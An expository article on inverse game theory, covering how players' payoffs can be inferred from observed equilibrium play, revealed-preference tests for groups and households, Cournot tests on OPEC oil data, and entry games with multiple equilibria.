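# Inverse game theory: inferring players and payoffs from joint behaviour

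## What it means to infer payoffs from play

Inverse game theory infers what several interacting agents want from a record of what they did. Ordinary game theory does the reverse, predicting how agents will behave from what each of them wants. Economists worked on versions of the inverse question long before computer scientists did. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) state it in a general form in *Inverse Game Theory*: which payoffs could have motivated the equilibrium behaviour we observe? The question comes up wherever people take one another into account when they choose, as bidders do in an auction or drivers do on a road network.

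### Games, equilibria and regret

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's payoffs. A player has a payoff for every combination of actions, one action per player. The payoff is a number, and a higher number means the player wants that combination more. Payoffs, often called utilities, can reflect anything the player cares about, not just money.

A standard example is the "battle of the sexes". Two players, Row and Column, each choose between the opera and a football match. They would like to end up in the same place, but Row prefers the opera and Column prefers the football. In the version that Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, use, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's number first:

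| | Column: opera | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| Row: opera | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: football | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over one's own actions, such as going to the opera 60% of the time. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. If Column chooses by tossing a fair coin, the opera is worth 1.5 to Row on average and the football is worth 1, so the opera is Row's best response.

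In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Both going to the opera is one, and both going to the football is another. There is also a mixed one, where Row goes to the opera 60% of the time and Column 40%. Against that Column, Row expects 1.2 from either action and has no reason to favour one. (That a single game can have several equilibria is a serious complication for anyone reasoning backwards from behaviour.)

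A correlated equilibrium allows the players' choices to depend on a common signal. Suppose that a mediator tosses a coin and tells both players "opera" on heads and "football" on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the advice if the other follows it, and each now averages 2.5 instead of the 1.2 of the mixed Nash equilibrium. Formally, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution p over joint actions such that, for each player and each pair of that player's actions j and k,

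Σ p(j, others) · u(j, others) ≥ Σ p(j, others) · u(k, others),

where u is the player's payoff and the sum runs over everything the others might do. In words, a player whom the mediator tells to play j does at least as well by playing j as by switching to k. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players randomise independently.

A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by making the best single choice every time. Suppose Row goes to the football on ten evenings running, while Column goes to the opera on seven of them. Row earns 6. Going to the opera every time would have earned 21, so Row's regret is 15, or 1.5 per evening. At a Nash equilibrium no player has any expected regret, and Candogan and colleagues define an approximate version, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. Regret also gives a reason to take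 correlated equilibrium seriously as a description of behaviour, since, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers note, correlated equilibrium arises naturally when players learn from repeated play.

### The inverse question and its uses

The inverse problem is to infer payoffs from behaviour, given a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium. It reverses the forward problem, which is to predict behaviour from payoffs and a solution concept. Rationalising behaviour means finding payoffs under which it satisfies the assumed concept. The analyst has to get that concept from somewhere other than the data, and will infer the wrong payoffs by assuming that players never make mistakes when they do.

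One reason to infer payoffs from play is to test a theory. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that an experimenter should check whether any payoffs fit the observed play, because if none do, the model of the players is wrong. Another reason is to forecast, using payoffs to link past behaviour to future behaviour. A more ambitious use is to predict what the same players would do under a different auction format, or with a road closed. Past frequencies alone can't provide this prediction, because they will change when the rules do. Someone who designs the rules needs such predictions before choosing among possible rules. Anyone trying to build a policy or a machine that serves people also needs to find out what those people want, and their conduct is often the best available record of that.

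### A two-by-two example

Suppose an analyst watches Row and Column play the same game many times. Both of them use both of their actions, and the analyst assumes that they are at a Nash equilibrium. Row's payoffs are unknown:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | b |
| Bottom | c | d |

Column plays Left with probability q. Top therefore earns Row qa + (1 − q)b on average, and Bottom earns qc + (1 − q)d. If either earned more than the other, Row would play only that one. So a Row who mixes must be earning the same from both, which gives

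q(a − c) = (1 − q)(d − b).

Here a − c is Row's gain from playing Top instead of Bottom when Column plays Left, and d − b is Row's gain from playing Bottom instead of Top when Column plays Right. If Column plays Left 25% of the time, the equation implies that a − c is three times d − b, which is all the analyst learns about Row.

Row's own frequencies don't appear in the equation, so we infer Row's payoffs from Column's frequencies. Likewise, we infer Column's payoffs from Row's frequencies, because Column also has to be indifferent. This is odd if one is used to thinking about a single chooser, where picking something often is a sign of liking it.

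The equation also doesn't determine whether the players want to meet or avoid each other. Let Top and Left mean "go to the harbour" and Bottom and Right mean "go to the station". Row may be looking for Column, and value a meeting at 3 at the harbour and 1 at the station. Column is at the harbour a quarter of the time, so each place is worth 0.75 to Row on average. But Row may instead be hiding from Column, and value a meeting at −3 at the harbour and −1 at the station. Each place is then worth −0.75, and Row is again indifferent. Column's payoffs are ambiguous in the same way, so the record is equally consistent with two friends trying to meet, two enemies avoiding each other, or either player chasing the other.

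This doesn't matter for some purposes, but it matters a lot for counterfactuals. Write k for d − b, so that a − c is 3k, and suppose that a new toll costs Row 1 unit of payoff for each trip to the harbour. If the players settle at a mixed equilibrium again, Column must now go to the harbour with probability 1/4 + 1/(4k) to keep Row indifferent. That probability is 50% if k = 1, 27.5% if k = 10, and 12.5% if Row is a fugitive with k = −2. All three versions of Row fit the original record perfectly, but the toll raises the probability from 25% in the first two cases and lowers it in the third.

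Mixing yields an equation, but if Row always plays Top, the analyst gets only an inequality, q(a − c) ≥ (1 − q)(d − b), and the set of payoffs that fit is much larger. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which almost identical records of play can support very different conclusions about payoffs. If Column always plays the first action and Row always plays the second, Row's payoff from the second action must be at least as high as from the first. If Row instead plays the first action with some tiny probability, the two payoffs must be equal.

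### Three standing ambiguities

Some of what the example failed to settle is peculiar to mixed play in small games. Three ambiguities, though, recur throughout the subject.

All-zero payoffs fit any behaviour. A player who gets zero in every case is indifferent among all actions, so every action is a best response and every pattern of play is an equilibrium. Excluding zeros doesn't solve the problem. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) makes the same point about a game in which both players receive some constant c at every outcome, which an observer who sees only play cannot distinguish from the true game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the numbers describing a player's payoffs to add up to one, which excludes the all-zero answer, but they acknowledge that constant payoffs still satisfy this requirement in some classes of games. They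 suggest choosing among the remaining payoffs by a further criterion, such as a preference for payoffs with few non-zero entries, though this criterion is the analyst's choice and the data neither support nor oppose it.

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number also leaves their behaviour unchanged, since it preserves every comparison the player makes. So we can't infer from play how strongly a player cares about the outcomes, as the toll example showed. We also can't compare inferred payoffs between players. If Row's run from 0 to 3 and Column's from 0 to 300, it doesn't follow that Column cares more, and adding the two together doesn't measure what is good for both.

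The remaining ambiguity is specific to games and is the easiest to overlook. Adding a term to Row's payoff that depends only on Column's action doesn't change how Row's actions compare, because the term is the same whichever action Row takes. Candogan and colleagues illustrate this with the battle of the sexes, giving Row an extra 1 whenever Column goes to the opera, whatever Row does. Row's payoffs in the opera column rise from 3 and 0 to 4 and 1, but the gap is still 3 and all the equilibria stay the same. Two games that differ only by such terms are "strategically equivalent", and Candogan and colleagues call the part that cancels the nonstrategic component. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, also call it the game's "externalities", a good name because it includes much of how other people's conduct affects us.

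The prisoner's dilemma shows how much can hide there. Each of two players cooperates or defects:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always gains a player 1, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Now subtract 3 from each player's payoff whenever the *other* one cooperates:

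| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting still gains exactly 1 in every case, and both players still defect. But here mutual defection is the best outcome for both of them, and "cooperating" hurts the other player. An observer who sees two people defect forever cannot tell from their play whether they would both be better off cooperating or already have their best outcome.

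The point holds beyond this one example. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Candogan and colleagues prove that for any game with a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, there is a strategically equivalent game whose pure Nash equilibria are exactly its Pareto optimal outcomes. A result by So and Ma has the same limit. They show that mixed equilibria that are stable, in a certain sense, under simple learning rules are also ones that the players could not all improve on together. But they can show this only up to strategic equivalence, because the learning rules they study don't respond to the nonstrategic component.

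We therefore can't tell from equilibrium play alone whether others help or harm a player. Altruism is hard to infer from it for the same reason. If Row is glad when Column has a good evening, and Column's evening depends only on where Column goes, then Row's goodwill doesn't affect Row's choices, and neither would spite. Concern for others can affect a player's choices only where those choices make a difference to the others. None of this matters for predicting play of the same game. It matters when the rules change so that Row can influence Column's choice, for example by paying Column to stay at home, because the amount Row would pay depends on the term that cancelled.

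### Identified payoffs and identified sets

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. In the harbour example, the ratio of a − c to d − b is identified, provided that Row is not indifferent everywhere, but the sizes of the two differences are not. The identified set, which machine-learning papers call the feasible payoff set or feasible reward set, contains all payoffs consistent with the data and the assumptions. More observations of the same kind let the analyst locate the set's boundaries more precisely, but shrinking it requires a new kind of data or a stronger assumption.

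For most of the twentieth century, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), researchers treated identification as all or nothing and adopted whatever assumptions would give a single answer, even when those assumptions were hard to defend. Partial identification instead uses weaker, more credible assumptions and reports the whole set of answers consistent with the data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, reviews three decades of such work and stresses that such a set can be very informative without revealing the exact value. Barbara and colleagues take this approach to games, arguing that an analyst should recover the full set first and pick a particular payoff later, when the application gives a reason to. The argument seems right for counterfactuals. The ambiguity is harmless if every payoff in the set gives the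 same prediction, but it is better to know when the predictions differ, as they did with the toll.

### The one-agent version

The same problem exists for a single agent, where machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. The agent's actions change the state of its environment, and it collects a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the task is to infer the reward function from a policy assumed to be optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is typically large, a problem they called degeneracy, and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. To choose from the set, they proposed finding the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which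 is a linear program that computers can solve efficiently. They also added a penalty which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. These heuristics pick an answer but don't remove the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, a point they trace to Russell in 1998.

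All of this also applies to games, but in a game each player's environment includes other players pursuing unknown aims of their own, so the analyst has to infer several sets of payoffs at once.

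## Testing whether joint choices fit any preferences (from 1967)

Before inferring what several people want, an analyst can test whether any payoffs would explain their choices. Economists first did this for a single buyer. Given a list of prices and purchases, they asked whether any utility function, whatever its formula, would have led the buyer to make those purchases. This approach is called revealed preference, and its central result comes from Sydney Afriat's *The Construction of a Utility Function from Expenditure Data* (1967).

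### Afriat's test for one buyer

Suppose that on occasion k the prices are p_k and the buyer takes the bundle of goods x_k. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. Assume also that the buyer always wants more of every good, which excludes the all-zero payoffs that would otherwise fit anything. Afriat's theorem holds that the purchases fit some utility function exactly when there are numbers u_k, and positive numbers λ_k, such that for every pair of occasions k and s

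u_s ≤ u_k + λ_k p_k·(x_s − x_k).

Here u_k is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion k, and λ_k is what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at the time. The last factor is how much more the other bundle would have cost on occasion k. If the other bundle would have cost less, the inequality requires it to have lower utility, because the buyer could have bought it and had money left over.

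For example, a buyer takes one apple on Monday, when an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and one pear on Tuesday, when the prices are reversed. Each time, the other fruit would have cost 1 more. The inequalities are u_2 ≤ u_1 + λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 + λ_2, and setting all four numbers to 1 satisfies them. The theorem also gives a utility function that fits, found by replacing x_s with any bundle and taking the smallest of the right-hand sides. For a apples and b pears, this is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. Many other solutions exist, including some that value the apple more and some that value the pear more. The buyer could never afford the fruit they didn't take, so the purchases are no evidence of which one they prefer.

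Now suppose the buyer takes the pear on Monday and the apple on Tuesday, each time paying 2 when the other fruit costs 1. This example comes from *Interdependent Preferences, Potential Games and Household Consumption* (Deb, 2008). The inequalities become u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2. Adding them gives λ_1 + λ_2 ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ_1 and λ_2 are positive, so no utility function of this kind fits the choices.

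The same test can be stated in terms of cycles. Suppose the buyer could have afforded x_2 when choosing x_1, x_3 when choosing x_2, and so on. Then x_1 must not have been strictly cheaper than the last bundle in the chain when the buyer chose that last bundle. Economists call this condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that either version is easy to compute, since Afriat's inequalities are a linear program with N² constraints and 2N unknowns for N purchases. The data can also help predict the next purchase, though usually only by narrowing it to the set of affordable bundles that would keep the whole record consistent with GARP.

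### Several choosers at a Nash equilibrium

One person's consumption may change what another wants. For example, a neighbour's new car can make someone less satisfied with their own. If Afriat's buyer had a neighbour, the buyer might have failed the test only because something the neighbour did on Tuesday made apples more attractive.

Deb assumes Nash equilibrium but allows these effects to take any form. The analyst can then compare a person's choices only across occasions on which everybody else consumed exactly the same things. The choices fit some payoffs if and only if each person satisfies GARP within each such group of occasions. The buyer of overpriced fruit still fails if the neighbour bought one pear on both days, but passes if the neighbour's purchases differed at all, because the two days can no longer be compared. Real consumption rarely repeats exactly, so almost any record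 would pass.

A different kind of data is more informative. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, considers an analyst who sees what players do as the actions open to them vary. A record of this kind fits Nash equilibrium if there are preferences, one set per player, for which the observed joint actions are exactly the pure-strategy equilibria of every restricted game. Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, restates the two conditions that Sprumont found to be necessary and sufficient:

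- Persistence under contraction: if the players choose a joint action from a large game, they also choose it from any smaller game that still contains it. Where only one player has a real choice, and some of what that player chose from the larger set is still available, the player must not start choosing things from the smaller set that they passed over before.
- Persistence under expansion: if the players choose a joint action in each of two games, they also choose it in the game that pools each player's actions from both.

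Both conditions follow from the definition of equilibrium. Removing actions can't create a profitable deviation, and any deviation in the pooled game was already available in one of the two original games. Surprisingly, no further condition is needed.

Such data would settle part of the harbour example, because an analyst who sees where Row goes when Column is confined to the harbour learns directly whether Row is looking for Column or hiding. But the test requires many observations. Two players have nine restricted games if they have two actions each, and 225 if they have four each. Lee notes that Galambos later found a version of the test for incomplete records. The theorem also requires every restricted game to have an equilibrium in pure strategies, so it does not cover a pursuer and a fugitive.

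Lee also examines whether the players could be in pure conflict, where whatever one prefers the other disprefers. Suppose they choose both (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) when every action is available, as two people trying to coordinate might. In a game of pure conflict they would also have to choose (Up, Right) and (Down, Left), because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Lee proves that this property, interchangeability, is the only condition that pure conflict adds to Sprumont's two. A violation therefore rules out pure conflict, but satisfying the condition doesn't establish it. For example, two people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma satisfy it because they never choose more than one outcome, yet both would gain from cooperating.

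Sprumont's results similarly show that selfish play can be hard to tell from cooperation. With two players who settle on a single outcome each time, any behaviour that fits Nash equilibrium also fits some pair of preferences under which the players always reach a Pareto optimal outcome, though the converse is false. For example, mutual defection is the equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and its strategically equivalent game, but it is Pareto optimal only in the second, where it is best for both players.

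### Games with a potential

If unrestricted externalities make the consumption test too weak, one remedy is to restrict them. A potential is a single function of everybody's actions that tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes their own action, the change in their payoff equals the change in the potential. The battle of the sexes has one:

| | Column: opera | Column: football |
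|---|---|---|
| Row: opera | 3 | 1 |
| Row: football | 0 | 3 |

If Row moves from the opera to the football while Column stays at the opera, Row's payoff and the potential both fall by 3. If Column moves to the football while Row stays at the opera, Column's payoff and the potential both fall by 2. The potential is highest at the two pure equilibria.

Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, gives the example of two families who care about status. Each family's utility is the sum of a term for its own consumption and a term for status. The game has a potential if the status term is the same for both, even if they value cars and restaurant meals differently. (Other researchers have used potential games to model a single person as a rational and an emotional process.)

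A potential alone adds little. Deb shows that with two observations it has no more testable content than the general model. The test becomes useful once the potential is also concave, which roughly means that its slope falls as consumption rises. Write x_t^i for what person i consumes in period t. Deb's multi-agent version of Afriat's theorem is that the data fit Nash equilibrium with a concave potential exactly when there are numbers V_t, and positive numbers λ_t^i, such that for every pair of periods t and s

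V_s ≤ V_t + Σ_i λ_t^i p_t·(x_s^i − x_t^i).

The formula has one V per period for the whole group and a separate value of money for each person. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so V_s is at most V_t plus the slope at t times the change in consumption. Because each person plays a best response, the slope in their own consumption depends on the prices they faced. With one person, the formula is Afriat's.

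Deb also gives a case that fails the test even when the analyst sees only total consumption and individual incomes. Two people each have 7 to spend in each of two periods. In the first period, the two goods are priced at 1 and 2, and together the people buy 2 units of the first good and 6 of the second. In the second period, the prices are swapped, and so are the total quantities. However the goods were divided, each person's bundle from either period would have cost less than 7 at the other period's prices. The inequalities then require V_1 to be less than V_2 and V_2 to be less than V_1.

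Such data fit again if concavity is dropped, so a failure may mean that the potential isn't concave rather than that people weren't playing an equilibrium. Passing is ambiguous too, because a group that passes could be rivals with their own tastes or people who all want the same thing. In proving the theorem, Deb constructs payoffs that fit by giving every player the potential as their utility function.

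### Cournot competition and the oil market

Firms are a more concrete case, because economists are willing to assume that they seek profit. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price depends on total output. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, ask whether prices and outputs alone could refute the model. They assume that each firm's costs stay the same across observations, but let the demand curve change freely, as long as a larger total output never raises the price.

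A firm that sells one more unit earns the price minus the cost of making that unit, but also slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. These effects balance at the firm's most profitable output. Let P be the price, Q_i firm i's output and c_i its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Then (P − c_i)/Q_i must equal the steepness of the demand curve, which is the same for all firms, so a firm that produces twice as much as another must have twice the margin, P − c_i. Carvajal and colleagues prove that essentially any record fits this condition if costs can take any shape, so they add the common assumption that marginal cost doesn't fall as a firm produces more. The test is then a linear program that looks for marginal costs satisfying both requirements.

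In their two-firm example, the price is initially 4 and the firms produce 60 and 110. Later both firms cut back, to 50 and 100, and the price rises to 10. The smaller firm now has half the output of the larger one, so it must have half the margin. The larger firm's margin can't exceed the price of 10, so the smaller firm's margin is at most 5 and its marginal cost is at least 5. Its marginal cost must also have been at least 5 when it was producing 60, but the price was only 4, so a Cournot firm would not have produced the last unit.

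Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to monthly crude oil production from January 1973 to April 2009, by 12 members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and seven other countries. They split the record into short windows, so that costs would have little time to change, and tested every group of a given size. For pairs of OPEC members over three months, this gave 28,644 data sets, of which 8,138 failed. The share of data sets that failed was as follows:

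| Countries tested | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC, 2 | 28% | 65% | 90% |
| OPEC, 3 | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| OPEC, 6 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-OPEC, 2 | 44% | 83% | 96% |
| Non-OPEC, 3 | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Non-OPEC, 6 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

(The entries of 100% are rounded.) These rates have to rise with the number of countries and months, because a data set fails whenever any part of it does. Countries outside OPEC failed more often than its members, so the failures aren't good evidence of a cartel. Measurement error could also explain them, since a single pair of inconsistent figures is enough to fail. Later work that allows for errors in the quantities cannot reject the Cournot model at the 5% level.

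Passing the test would not have ruled out collusion by OPEC either. Carvajal and colleagues show that any record of prices and outputs is consistent with perfect collusion. If every firm has the same tiny, constant cost per unit, a cartel's total profit doesn't depend on which firm produces what, and for each observation there is a demand curve that makes the observed total output the cartel's most profitable choice. The test can, however, detect differences in how competitively firms behave. Suppose each firm acts as if an extra unit of its own output would raise total output by some factor θ. In Cournot's model θ is 1 for every firm, and higher values mean less competitive behaviour. Multiplying every firm's θ by the same number doesn't change the test result, so a failure counts against every value of θ that all firms could share, and a pass is compatible with any of them. An analyst who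 knows something about the slope of demand can narrow the range of possible values.

The difficulty extends beyond oil. Xie (2023) studies games in which each player has two actions and everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and defines collusion as maximising a weighted sum of the players' payoffs. Xie shows that observed choices can't distinguish this model from equilibrium play with a restriction on how players affect one another and a particular rule for selecting among equilibria. Passing a test of this kind shows only that the players could have behaved as the model assumes, not that they did, or that the payoffs the analyst constructed are theirs.

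### Households seen through their total purchases

In many groups the analyst can't even see who did what. A household survey may record how much a couple spent on food but not who ate it. Economists long treated such a household as one person with one utility function, which they call the unitary model. Deb describes mounting evidence against it in household data. Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative, the collective model, in *Rational Household Labor Supply* (1988), and *Collective Labor Supply and Welfare* (1992). Each member has their own utility function, and the model leaves open how they bargain. It assumes only that the result is efficient, meaning Pareto optimal among the choices the household can afford. The household then behaves as if it maximised

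u_A + μ·u_B,

where μ is B's weight relative to A's. The weight can change with prices and incomes. If B gets a raise, B may get more say, and the household may buy different things even if its total budget and both members' tastes are the same.

Letting the weights shift can explain many joint choices, perhaps too many. Suppose our fruit buyer, who took the more expensive fruit on both days, is a couple. If the Monday pear was all for A and the Tuesday apple was all for B, neither of them has been inconsistent, because power moved from A to B overnight. Deb finds the assumption of shifting weights "somewhat ad hoc".

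Knowing something about who consumed what makes the model testable again. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, developed a revealed preference version of the model. Krishnamurthy describes a later version for private goods, in which the analyst sees the totals and a minimum amount that each member consumed. The data fit if the totals can be divided, respecting those minimums, so that every member separately passes Afriat's test. Suppose A ate at least half of the fruit on each day. If A had half a pear on Monday and half an apple on Tuesday, A's portion cost 1 each day when the other day's portion would have cost only 0.5, which violates GARP. Every other division that gives A at least half also violates GARP, so no efficient household fits the data. The computation is harder than Afriat's because the analyst has to search over unknown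 divisions as well as unknown utilities, and it needs a mixed-integer program rather than a linear one.

### Recovering the sharing rule

Fitting a model to the data is easier than recovering what each member wants. Deb reports Chiappori and Ekeland's result that the general collective model is not identified, because a continuum of different preferences and decision processes generates the same household behaviour. Recovering preferences requires further assumptions, usually that goods are private and that each member cares about their own consumption. An efficient household then acts as if it first divided its budget and let each member spend their part as they liked. The sharing rule is the function that gives each member's part, depending on prices, incomes and anything else that affects bargaining.

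Two kinds of information help to find it. One is a good that only one member uses, such as women's clothing in a household with one woman. The other is a "distribution factor", something that affects bargaining power but not tastes or the total budget. A change in the law on dividing property after divorce might be one.

A made-up example shows how the two work together. Suppose prices are fixed, and when a couple's budget rises by 100, spending on the wife's clothes rises by 6 and on the husband's by 4. A new divorce law then raises spending on her clothes by 3 and lowers spending on his by 3. The law had the same effect on her clothes as adding 50 to the household budget, and the same effect on his as cutting the budget by 75. If s is the part of each extra unit of budget that goes to her, the law must have given her 50s and taken 75(1 − s) from him. She gained what he lost, so the two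 amounts are equal, which means s is 0.6 and the law moved 30 from him to her. This shows how the couple shares the budget at the margin, without any data on who consumed anything except clothes.

The level of the sharing rule remains undetermined. Suppose the wife really gets 400 of a budget of 1,000. We could instead say that each spouse gets 500, but that she needs 100 more than we thought to reach any given level of utility and he needs 100 less. Each would buy the same clothes as before, and the couple's total purchases would be the same under every budget and law, as long as both shares remain large enough for these adjustments to make sense. This is a problem for anyone studying poverty or inequality within families, who would want to know how much each person gets. To find out, they would have to observe more of each person's consumption or assume more about each person's tastes.

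### Is the household efficient?

All of this assumes efficiency, but spouses may fail to reach an efficient agreement if they hide money from each other or can't commit to keeping a promise. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived a test of this assumption. For a single utility maximiser, the effect of the price of food on the demand for clothes, after compensating for the loss of purchasing power, must equal the effect of the price of clothes on the demand for food. An efficient couple can violate this symmetry, but only in a limited way, because prices can break it only by changing the single weight μ. In Canadian expenditure surveys, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they didn't reject the looser restrictions of the collective model for couples. This is decent evidence against treating a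 couple as one person, but weaker evidence for efficiency, since failing to reject a flexible model doesn't confirm it.

Farming allows a more direct test, because an efficient family should get as much as it can from its land and labour however it divides the proceeds. Deb cites Christopher Udry's *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (1996) as a reason to doubt that efficiency can safely be assumed. Udry compared plots in Burkina Faso on which members of the same household grew the same crop in the same year. Women's plots had markedly lower yields, because families put more labour and fertiliser into the men's. Udry estimated that households could have raised output by about 6% by dividing these inputs better among their plots. No bargaining weight can explain that loss, since the family could have grown more and left both spouses better off.

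## Entry games and the problem of several equilibria (from 1990)

Revealed preference tests don't allow for chance. Economists who studied competition between firms used statistics instead. They collected data on many similar markets, assumed that profits depend partly on things the firms can see and the analyst can't, and estimated how profits depend on everything else. They often studied firms' decisions whether to enter a market. Firms usually keep their profits secret, but anyone can see which firms operate in a town, and each of those firms presumably expects to make money given who else is there.

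Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss developed this approach in *Entry in Monopoly Markets* (1990), which covers car dealers, and *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991). In the two-firm version that de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, describes, firm i's profit from entering is

x_i·β_i + δ_i·y_j + u_i.

Here x_i stands for things the analyst observes, such as the town's population, and u_i for things only the firms observe. y_j is 1 if the rival enters and 0 if it doesn't, so a negative δ_i means the rival's entry hurts firm i. The analyst wants to estimate β_i and δ_i. By convention, a firm that stays out earns zero whatever its rival does. This sets to zero the nonstrategic component, which the analyst can't infer from entry decisions.

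In an entry game, the same payoffs can lead to more than one outcome. If two firms are considering opening a pharmacy in a town that can support only one, there are two equilibria, one for each firm that might open there. Analysts usually estimate a model by calculating the probability of each outcome under given payoffs, then finding the payoffs that make the data most probable. But the payoffs don't determine which pharmacy opens, so the analyst can't calculate these probabilities without knowing the rule that selects between the equilibria. Econometricians had traditionally required a model to predict a unique outcome. In an entry game, as Molinari explains, this amounts to assuming that at least one firm's entry has no effect on the other, which rules out the competition they wanted to measure.

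### Two firms and an unknown selection rule

Suppose that each of two firms makes a profit in any market it has to itself. If its rival is there too, firm i makes a profit only if e_i ≥ t_i, where e_i measures how well the market suits the firm. Both firms know e_1 and e_2. The analyst knows only that they are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. So t_i is the share of markets in which firm i couldn't withstand a rival, and the analyst wants to find t_1 and t_2. If the firms play pure strategies, there are four kinds of market:

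| Who can withstand a rival | Share of markets | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | (1 − t_1)(1 − t_2) | Both enter |
| Firm 1 only | (1 − t_1)t_2 | Firm 1 alone |
| Firm 2 only | t_1(1 − t_2) | Firm 2 alone |
| Neither firm | t_1t_2 | Firm 1 alone or firm 2 alone |

Call the markets in the last row contested, and let s be the fraction of them that firm 1 gets. Now suppose that both firms enter 25% of markets, firm 1 is alone in 50%, and firm 2 is alone in 25%. Then

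(1 − t_1)(1 − t_2) = 0.25,

(1 − t_1)t_2 + s·t_1t_2 = 0.5.

The frequency of firm 2 alone adds nothing, because the three frequencies sum to one. That leaves two equations for three unknowns, but s must lie between 0 and 1. The left side of the second equation is (1 − t_1)t_2 if s is 0, and t_2 if s is 1, so

(1 − t_1)t_2 ≤ 0.5 ≤ t_2.

The first equation implies that (1 − t_1)t_2 equals (1 − t_1) − 0.25, which is at most 0.5 only if t_1 is at least 0.25. The other inequality requires 1 − t_2 to be at most 0.5. Since 1 − t_1 equals 0.25 divided by 1 − t_2, this means that 1 − t_1 is at least 0.5, so t_1 is at most 0.5. The identified set is therefore the curve (1 − t_1)(1 − t_2) = 0.25 with t_1 between 0.25 and 0.5.

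At one end of the curve, t_1 and t_2 are both 0.5. The firms withstand competition equally well, and firm 1 is alone more often only because it gets every contested market. At the other end, t_1 is 0.25 and t_2 is 0.67. Firm 1 withstands competition much better than firm 2, so it is alone more often even though firm 2 gets every contested market. An analyst can get a single answer only by adding an assumption. Assuming that a coin toss decides the contested markets, for example, gives t_1 = 0.36 and t_2 = 0.61.

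### Counting entrants

A contested market has exactly one entrant, whichever firm it is, so the number of entrants doesn't depend on the selection rule. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore tried to explain how many firms enter instead of which ones, which allows ordinary estimation to work again. Steven Berry did the same for airlines in *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry* (1992).

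In the example, counting entrants gives only the first equation. If the firms are identical, t_1 and t_2 must both be 0.5. If they can differ, any t_1 from 0 to 0.75 fits, a wider range than before, because the analyst has ignored who entered. Differences between markets, such as in population, can supply further equations. But when there are more than two firms and they differ, the number of entrants may itself depend on the selection rule, because a town may have room for either one large store or two small ones.

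Counting also fails when players want to act together, as an example from Boyan Jovanovic's *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (1989) shows. Suppose that adopting a technology is worth δ to each of two players if the other adopts it too, and nothing otherwise. Each player's cost of adopting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither player adopting is always an equilibrium. Both adopting is also an equilibrium if both costs are below δ, which happens with probability δ². If both adopt in 16% of cases, δ might be 0.4, with the players adopting whenever doing so is an equilibrium, or 0.8, with the players adopting in only a quarter of those cases. Unless we know how the players select between the equilibria, we can conclude only that δ is at least 0.4.

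### Bounds without a selection rule

Elie Tamer turned this reasoning into a general approach in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (2003), and with Federico Ciliberto in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (2009). An outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is one of the equilibria. When the outcome is that only firm 1 enters, this gives the inequalities from the example, (1 − t_1)t_2 ≤ 0.5 ≤ t_2. The analyst keeps all payoffs that satisfy such inequalities, without assuming anything about the rule that selects among equilibria. That rule may even depend on things that only the firms can see.

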